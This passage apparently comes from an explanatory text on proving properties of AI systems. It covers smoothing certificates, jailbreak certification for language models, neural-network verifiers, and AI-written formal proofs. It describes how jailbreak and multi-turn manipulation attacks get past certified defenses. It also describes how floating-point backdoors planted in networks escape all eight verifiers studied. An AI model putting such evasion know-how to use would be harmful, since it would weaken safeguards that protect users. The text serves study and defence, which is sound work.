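These certificates guarantee only that a label won't change, not that it is correct. If *f* labels nearly all noisy copies of a wolf photo "husky", the software will certify "husky" with a large radius. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always returns the same label, which is stable at every radius. If 95 percent of the scans in a medical dataset are healthy, a program that labels every scan healthy will miss every tumour but still have a certified accuracy of 95 percent at any radius.

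Certified accuracy includes correctness only because the researchers already know the right labels of the test images. Someone who submits a new photograph gets a label and a radius, but no certificate that the label is correct. The 71 percent figure is a statistical estimate, so certified labels can be wrong much more often under distribution shift, even though the certificates of stability still hold.

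There is no precise specification of what a photograph shows, so the stability requirement also serves as a substitute. "The label must not change within distance 0.5" is precise enough to prove, but each proof covers only the images close to one particular image.

### What lies outside the ball

The images within a given distance of *x* form a ball, and many harmless-looking changes fall outside it. Brightening a whole photograph by one level out of 255 changes all 150,528 numbers by 1/255, and the length of that change is

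$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255}\approx 1.5$$

Changing every colour value in a picture by one level gives a change of length about 1.5, which is three times the radius of 0.5, although no one would notice the difference. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel is usually a much larger change, with a length of about 7.6 if neighbouring pixels typically differ by 5 levels. Rotation, fog and rain also change most of the pixels. An object of a kind the classifier has no label for is a different problem, because the classifier still has to choose one of its 1,000 labels and may certify that choice.

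Researchers have extended smoothing to some of these changes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites work that certifies robustness to rotations and translations, and a more general version for other transformations. Each certificate covers only transformations described mathematically in advance, and rotation is easier to describe this way than weather.

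The brightness example shows a general weakness of the method. If an attacker may change each of *d* numbers by up to *t*, the total change can have length *t*√*d*, so a radius *R* protects against a change of only *R*/√*d* per number. A radius of 1 covers a change of 9 levels in every pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image, but less than one level in a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

Certifying such a photograph against a change of 8 levels in every pixel would require a radius of about 12. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, and that much noise would make almost every image unrecognisable.

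Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. For example, if each pixel of a small image becomes a block of sixteen, averaging over each block cuts the noise to a quarter. The system can then use four times the noise and certify four times the radius. But changing every pixel by a fixed amount is also a change four times as long in the larger image, so the larger radius only keeps the protection per pixel from getting worse.

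### Certificates for language models

Text has no direct equivalent of a small change in brightness. One substitute is the number of words changed. If each word in a 20-word prompt has five synonyms, the prompt has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to test individually.

Smoothing can work here too, by deleting random words instead of adding noise. Suppose the system classifies many copies of a 20-word prompt, each keeping only five random words, and 80 percent of the copies get the label "harmless". If an attacker replaces one word, the new word appears in a quarter of the copies. At worst, all of those copies change label, which still leaves 55 percent for "harmless". Two replaced words would affect 45 percent of the copies and could overturn the majority, so the certificate covers only one replacement.

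Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *CluCERT* that such methods don't check whether the altered copies still mean the same thing, which makes the certified bounds loose. CluCERT filters the copies by meaning before the vote and certifies larger changes with less computation. It targets synonym substitution, so its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt or adds a paragraph.

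Generated text is harder to certify than a label. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which studies attacks through corrupted training data, explains that certifying one token at a time doesn't work because each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the third. Requiring the output to stay the same is also the wrong goal, since a reply that begins with "To" instead of "You" may be just as harmless.

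*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gets around this by having a second classifier label each reply as harmful or harmless, and certifying that label instead of the wording, which can then vary freely. But the certificate now depends on the second classifier. If that classifier labels a harmful reply as harmless, the system can certify the wrong label.

According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), SmoothLLM was the first method to provide a formal certificate against jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a vote on whether the model's replies show a successful attack. The proof assumes that the attack stops working once at least *k* of its characters have changed.

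The guarantee depends heavily on *k*. Suppose the attack is a string of 100 characters, each character changes with probability 10 percent, and there are nine copies. If *k* is 5, each copy has a 2.4 percent chance of escaping disruption, and the attack wins the vote about once in a million tries. If *k* is 15, each copy has a 93 percent chance of escaping, and the attack nearly always wins. The attacker determines the true value of *k*, and defenders can only estimate it from attacks they have seen. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* makes the assumption more plausible by allowing a disrupted attack to succeed with some small probability, but defenders still have to estimate that probability from known attacks.

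Attacks spread over a conversation are a separate threat. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* cites experiments in which psychological manipulation over several turns raised the attack success rate by up to 32 percentage points. Such attacks use ordinary sentences, which usually keep their meaning when a few characters change.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle both images and text, finds that certification applies most naturally to single components such as the image encoder. It remains difficult to certify the whole path from the input to the text the model generates and the instructions it follows. An agent that reads web pages is especially exposed because an attacker can write an entire page instead of altering a few words on an existing one.

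## Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

Smoothing certificates are statistical and cover only inputs close to one example. When a network has a few input variables with clear physical meanings, researchers can prove hard guarantees for large regions of inputs. Much of the early work on such guarantees concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### Ten properties of 45 networks

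ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories to its own aircraft, the ownship: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The original design looked up each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried that the table was too large for certified aircraft hardware. They trained neural networks to approximate it, which cut the memory needed to less than 3 megabytes.

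The advisory depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory. The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and gives every advisory a score, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 units between its inputs and outputs, and about 13,000 parameters.

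The developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that these tests can't rule out faulty advisories between the tested points. They wrote down ten properties the networks should have. One is that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a given property. It either finds one or shows that none exists, unless it runs out of time.

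| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties): never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
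| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| Three other checks of consistent advice | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |

The completed runs took about ten days in total. The 35 refutations in the second row were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues concluded that the property had been too strict. The refutation after "weak left" revealed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

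### Bounds on a network with two units

The units in these networks apply the function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A network with one input and two such units is enough to show how verification works:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

This is the absolute value of *x*, so the true maximum is 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is at most 1.5. Testing values of *x* one by one can't prove it, because there are infinitely many.

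*Interval arithmetic* calculates with the whole range at once. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(−*x*), so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method adds the largest values of the two terms even though they occur at different inputs, *x* = 1 and *x* = −1.

Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. For *x* between 0 and 1, the second term is always 0 and the first is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. For *x* between −1 and 0, the first term is always 0 and the second is at most 1, so *y* is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1.5.

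*Linear bound propagation* avoids the split here by remembering how each term depends on *x*. When *z* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the graph of ReLU(*z*) lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

For the two terms this gives (*x* + 1)/2 and (1 − *x*)/2. Their sum is exactly 1 because *x* cancels. In a deeper network, the verifier carries such lines from layer to layer, which gives a formula in the original inputs whose maximum is easy to calculate. The verifier also needs lines below the graph. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works, and the choice of slope affects how tight the final bound is.

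Bounding each ReLU with straight lines doesn't always give the network's true maximum. The network ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x*) never outputs a positive number, but no choice of lines can bring its upper bound on the same range below 0.5. At *x* = 0, the upper line for the first term is at least 0.5, and the lower line for the second can't be above 0. Splitting the range at 0 makes both terms linear on each side, so the bound falls to the true maximum, 0.

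### Branch-and-bound

*Branch-and-bound* combines these two steps. α,β-CROWN is a program of this type that won the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in both 2025 and 2026, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In outline, such a program works as follows:

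1. Search for an input that violates the property. If there is one, the property is false.
2. Otherwise, calculate a bound for the whole region by linear bound propagation. If the bound is good enough, the property is proved.
3. If not, split the problem in two and repeat the process on each part.

When a network has only five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the program can split the range of an input. A small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² parts. For a network with that many inputs, it is usually better to split on a unit, with one case where its ReLU passes the number through and another where it outputs 0. Once every unit is fixed to one case, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy, so the program always reaches an answer eventually, apart from rounding errors.

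The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. The β refers to a technique for including the conditions from earlier splits when calculating the bounds. Both run on graphics processors, which can handle many parts at once.

Reluplex instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It first lets the ReLUs take wrong values, then corrects them one at a time. It splits on a ReLU, trying its active and inactive cases separately, only after correcting it five times. Splitting on all 300 ReLUs would produce about 10⁹⁰ combinations. On the properties that involved a single network, Reluplex never needed more than 69 nested splits. Its successor, Marabou, combines this kind of search with bound propagation.

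### How hard verification can get

Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input violates a property is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. Here the proposed solution is an input, and checking it means running the network once. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it, so a method that solved it quickly in all cases would solve all of them quickly. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open, though most computer scientists expect that none does.

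The translation from one famous problem, 3-SAT, is short. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. For each condition, add a unit such as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-a-b-(1-c)\big)$$

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit outputs 0 when the condition holds and 1 when it fails. Two more units per variable calculate ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(2*a* − 1), which is 0 only if *a* is 0 or 1. All these quantities can be 0 together exactly when the formula has a solution. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables, because the organisers know the right answers in advance. In 2026, four programs solved all 100.

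Until recently, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* also implied that verification must take exponential time in the worst case. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Since the translation makes the network only a few times larger than the formula, verification time would have to grow exponentially too. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis, as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains, so this argument no longer holds.

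Verification won't get faster as a result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm still tries every combination on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. NP-completeness doesn't depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and a running time that grows more slowly than an exponential can still be too long for large networks. These results all concern the worst case, so they don't determine how hard a particular network is to verify.

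### What verifiers can handle in 2026

In 2026 three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in VNN-COMP, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The problems test the same ten properties, with the first four applied to all 45 networks. The programs proved that the property holds in 139 problems and refuted it in 47.

The competition has also grown. In 2025, eight teams entered, with 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 programs, 30 sets and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 94 percent of those in the main track. Its results on some of the sets show how much the networks and properties vary:

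| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | The controller is stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories are appropriate | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives a change of one brightness level per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions stay close to physical limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
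| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000–37 million | Errors stay within limits, or larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes, from one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network was not the hardest to verify. If the permitted changes are small enough, most units stay on the same side of zero, so the verifier needs few splits. The transformers are tiny by comparison, but they contain operations that straight lines approximate badly. Even networks trained to be easy to verify can be difficult. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six such image classifiers, in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and left 5 percent unsettled.

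A new file format also lets users state properties that compare two runs of a network, or two different networks. One such property is monotonicity, which means that raising an input never lowers the output.

Verifiers can have bugs. In the 2026 main track, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT 94 times for wrong results or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN once. Some errors may go unnoticed, because the organisers usually accept "proved" as correct unless another program finds a counterexample. Another program, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer problems and got full marks. That set leaves out most images with known counterexamples, so we can't tell from this result whether ACT is exceptionally good at transformers or has a bug.

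Vibecheck took second place with no penalties. The AI system Claude Code wrote it over two months under the direction of two researchers. But a good score is not enough reason to trust a verifier, whoever wrote it. It would be better for verifiers to output a proof that a small, sound checker can confirm, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

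Most of these proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, the number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The following sum therefore comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, although the correct answer is 1:

$$16{,}777{,}216+1-16{,}777{,}216$$

With 64-bit numbers the result is 1. It is also 1 in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer does the subtraction before adding the 1.

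Rounding can make the verifier itself give wrong results. Reluplex also uses floating-point numbers, because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks that exploited such errors in the optimisation software inside some verifiers. The same year, Jia and Rinard showed that attacks can succeed on a verified network when the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

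In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) describe both results and a deeper problem. Even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly proves something about the ideal network, while the deployed network may compute something else. They demonstrated this by adding a unit that calculates a sum like the one above to a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy. The sum's result depends on the precision or the order of addition, and it determines whether the network gives its normal answers or wrong ones.

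On a graphics processor, one of these networks was right 98 percent of the time when it processed ten images at once, but 0.1 percent of the time when it processed them one at a time. The software added the numbers in a different order for each batch size. The verifiers detected this backdoor. But all eight verifiers in the study, including two from the CROWN family, missed a backdoor that depended on a numerical precision other than the verifier's own, and another that only a few unusual orders of addition would trigger.

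Someone has to build such a backdoor. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the outputs very little, so a proof that leaves a margin will probably still hold. For a hard guarantee, engineers would have to fix the precision and order of operations on the deployed hardware and make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

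VNN-COMP has a similar problem with counterexamples very close to the boundary of a property. Since 2026 the organisers have run each counterexample in a fixed version of the software, and they count it as a refutation only if it violates the property exactly. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but a different computer might give a different verdict.

### From the network to the flight

A proof that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead doesn't show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. That also depends on how the aircraft moves after each advisory and what the system advises next. *Closed-loop* verification checks the network and the aircraft's motion together, because each output changes the next input.

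In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They generously assumed that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a collision as the aircraft being at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.

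Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The coarsest division has 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, use the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the ones where the system would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
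4. Repeat this second by second. If no earlier states remain, the cell is unreachable. If the aircraft end up more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, a normal encounter can end in that collision.

Step 3 is possible because the method rounds positions, speeds and headings before they enter the network, which leaves a finite number of inputs to try. The method doesn't need bounds on the network, so the network's size and design don't matter, and the numerical problems of other verifiers don't arise.

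The search found collisions within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow ownship is already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it when the system turns it back. Reluplex had proved most of its properties for these same networks, but those properties were too weak to imply safety.

Random simulation would have found few of these cases. It averaged about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters at constant altitude, and fewer than one per 20 million when the aircraft started at different altitudes. In 150 million encounters with different starting altitudes, the fastest ownship in a collision was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with the ownship at 964 feet per second.

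Bak and Tran also proved that the system with rounding never allows a collision when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, whatever the intruder's speed and direction. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. An engineer could keep the rounding in the finished product so that the proof would apply to it directly.

The analysis checks for collisions only once per second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross a danger zone 1,000 feet wide between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states. The proof also assumes that the intruder doesn't turn. An earlier proof for a simpler system, Horizontal CAS, could allow for sensor errors and slow pilots, but it fixed the speeds of both aircraft and took 227 hours of processor time.

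Another approach proves safety for a flight of any length by checking a single step. If engineers can find a region of states that contains no crash, and prove that one step of the controller and the physics from any state in the region leads to another state in it, then a system that starts there will never crash. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a second neural network defines the region, and a combined network represents the controller, the physics and the region so that an ordinary verifier can check them together. Three programs settled all 12 of these problems in 2026, proving six and refuting six, but the systems had only two to six state variables.

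### Why nobody can write the same properties for pedestrians

Each input to an ACAS Xu network is a measurement with a unit, so a condition like "the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship" can be written as limits on angles, distance and speeds. The developers also had a lookup table that gave the intended advisory in each situation. For the closed loop, they had equations of motion and a definition of collision in feet. Even so, one of the ten properties was too strict, and all ten together didn't guarantee safety.

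A pedestrian-detection network receives brightness values from a camera image, and no known formula on those values separates images that show a pedestrian from those that don't. Children, wheelchair users and people half hidden behind cars all count as pedestrians, but a poster of a person doesn't. If someone could write down the rule precisely, they wouldn't need to train a network. AI safety researchers disagree about how far precise specifications can extend beyond physical systems.

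Verifiers of image classifiers therefore prove the same substitute property as smoothing does, which is that the label is stable. In the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 properties and proved none. Even proofs of all 45 would have covered only images close to nine photographs.

Some researchers get around this by verifying a model of the camera along with the network. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, an aircraft steers along a taxiway using camera images. A generator network produces each image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene. The generator and the steering network together form one network with four inputs. Two of these have a physical meaning, so engineers can state properties in terms of position and heading, as with ACAS Xu. The property to be checked is that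 the steering command stays close to the value given by a simple formula. Several programs proved this in 59 of 60 cases and refuted it in the other.

But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator's training images included no snow, the proof may not apply to a snowy taxiway. It also may not apply to a pedestrian in a costume that the generator never produces.

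## Machine-checked proofs written by Claude for 123 software libraries

Tools that prove properties of neural networks can't yet handle leading language models, which are far larger than any network in the verification competition. But someone who uses a model's output may not need a proof about the model. If a separate program can establish that the output is correct, the user can rely on it however unreliable the model is. For example, if a model factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, multiplying the two numbers confirms the answer, and the same check would reject a wrong pair.

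Here the model is a *proposer* and the multiplication is a sound checker. When the checker rejects an answer, the proposer tries again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the average number of attempts is 1/*p*, so a model that is right one time in a hundred needs about a hundred attempts. A worse model takes longer or never finishes, but the checker still accepts no wrong answers, which gives a hard guarantee on the accepted answers.

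### Proof assistants

Most useful claims are harder to check than a product of two numbers. For these claims, the proposer has to supply a formal proof, and the checker is a *proof assistant*, a program that verifies every step of the proof. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two widely used proof assistants.

Both treat a statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in ordinary programming languages, and a proof as a program whose result has that type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a program that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in reverse order. If it returned them in the original order, the result would have the wrong type, and the proof assistant would reject the program. Checking a long proof consists of many small type checks like this one.

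The *kernel*, a small part of the proof assistant, does this checking. Because the kernel checks the finished proof, bugs in the tools that help people find proofs can't cause a false theorem to be accepted. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proofs one of the best applications of language models. If a model produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

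Until recently, people had to write these proofs, which took a lot of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, and that the operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

### How a test becomes a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) explains that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes.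 Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes a string of bytes to the library, for example as an image to decode.

Crashes matter for security because many of them come from memory errors, such as writing past the end of a *buffer*, a block of memory reserved for some data. An attacker who controls the excess bytes can sometimes take over the program.

However long a fuzzer runs, it tries only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The number of different inputs shorter than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a property of the compiled program:

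$$\text{for every input } x \text{ under 64 MB, the program exits normally on } x$$

This means that it exits without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The theorem therefore covers any condition that a programmer wrote into the test as an assertion, for example that decompressing a compressed file restores the original.

A proof can cover all these inputs because it follows the steps of the program instead of trying inputs one by one. Suppose a program reads a number *n* from a file and copies the next *n* bytes into a buffer of 100 bytes. The claim that it never writes outside the buffer is false, because *n* could be 150. If a programmer adds a line that rejects any file with *n* above 100, the claim becomes true. For any file that passes this check, after copying *i* bytes, the program copies another only if *i* is less than *n*. That byte goes to position *i*, counting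 from 0, which is inside the buffer because *i* < *n* ≤ 100.

Trying to prove a property can also reveal bugs. Without the extra line in the example, the proof gets stuck at the point where *n* may be too large. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

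The theorems concern compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs. The researchers used RISC-V, an open standard for these instructions. A proof about compiled code doesn't depend on the compiler, whereas a proof about source code can fail to protect users if the compiler translates the code incorrectly. This approach also works for any programming language, because the same model of the processor applies to all of them.

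Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq in a few weeks, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs because Rocq's kernel checked them.

### What the theorems cover

Claude proved the no-crash property for 239 entry points. The guarantee has clear limits:

| | Covered | Not covered |
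|---|---|---|
| Property | No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Whether the output is right, beyond what assertions require |
| Code | Everything the 239 tests can run | Functions that no test reaches |
| Inputs | All inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Program | Single-threaded, compiled for RISC-V, with all library code built in | Several threads, libraries loaded at run time, other processors |
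| Environment | A model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Faulty hardware and errors in the model |

An image decoder that turned every picture into a black rectangle would still have the no-crash property, unless an assertion ruled that out. The libraries can also have bugs in code that the tests don't reach. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the theorem applies only to the patched code. Claude couldn't prove the property for some other targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

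Most laptops and phones don't have RISC-V processors, and the same library compiled for another processor is a different program that needs its own proof. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the instruction set of most PCs. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V.

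In two cases Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports a proof that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python programs behave. That description could be wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95 percent of the programs, and the remaining differences, about 850, were all known edge cases. The hard guarantee covers only the interpreter's match to the description, because the evidence that the description matches Python is statistical.

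### Fermat's Last Theorem

In mathematics, the specification can be very short. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book around 1637, fits on one line:

$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n\quad\text{for all positive integers } a,b,c \text{ and all } n>2$$

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to write the proof in Lean, and people expected the project to take years.

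Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, from September 2026, reports that Claude formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days. Dozens of copies of the model worked together, following a simplified version of Wiles's proof, and a researcher occasionally suggested what to do next. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. This took about 6 billion output tokens.

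The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The researchers then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and shows which ones still need proofs. About 7 percent of the finished proof, not counting boilerplate, comes from the first attempts. The agents could reuse those parts because a theorem that Lean has accepted stays proved even if the plan behind it fails.

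The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of being wrong, the probability that all of them were right would be

$$0.9999^{29{,}500}\approx 0.05$$

In a long proof, an error rate that would be excellent for a human referee would leave almost no assurance that the whole proof is correct. A sound checker never accepts an invalid step, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as the proof gets longer.

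Lean accepted the proof, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool, comparator, confirmed that the theorem Claude proved is the same as Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. This check is necessary because a proof assistant would also accept a proof of an easier statement with the same name.

### Specifications and the code around the proof

Specifying software takes much more than one line. Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messenger Signal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) explain that one AI agent writes the specifications under human guidance and others search for proofs. The system proved, among other properties, that stealing a user's current keys doesn't reveal earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean and depend on about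 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. People have to judge whether those 26,000 lines describe what Signal's users need and how real processors behave, because Lean's kernel can't check that.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck because AI has made proofs easy to produce. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalize some of the company's code, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They write that the bugs were real, but that finding them doesn't settle whether the code is correct.

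A specification can also be correct but too weak. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved properties of it in Lean. One of the main theorems is

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x))=x\quad\text{for every } x \text{ shorter than 1 gigabyte}$$

A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy this theorem too, so lean-zip also needs its proofs about the compression format. The theorem also doesn't cover files that came from somewhere else, such as ones an attacker made by hand.

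*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post from April 2026, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed all the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked it to look for bugs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, nearly 106 million runs in total. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

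One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which has no proofs. This code doesn't check the file size that an archive declares. A 156-byte archive that declares a size of several exabytes makes lean-zip request more memory than the computer has and crash.

The other was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. The computer holds this sum in 64 bits, so it starts again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If *n* is that highest value, the result is

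$$24+(2^{64}-1)=2^{64}+23\ \longrightarrow\ 23$$

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them. This buffer overflow affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime was correct.

A proof about a complete compiled program would have had to deal with this function, because the runtime is part of the program. This is a strong argument for Anthropic's and Leip's approach. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that the approach removes some sources of error, but considers the remaining ones "still huge", because the models of the processor and of Linux could be wrong.

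Keles is optimistic about formal verification but wants people to state which properties they have proved and what the proof assumes, instead of calling software "formally verified". He contrasts proofs with bug reports, which anyone can confirm by running the program. A proof makes a claim about all inputs, so a mistake in any definition, in the model or in the prover can invalidate it. When proofs took years, readers could rely on peer review and on researchers who had reputations to lose. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which is too much to review in the same way. His proposal seems right, and it is practical, since he credits both Anthropic and Google DeepMind with stating what their proofs assume.

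### Bugs in the checker

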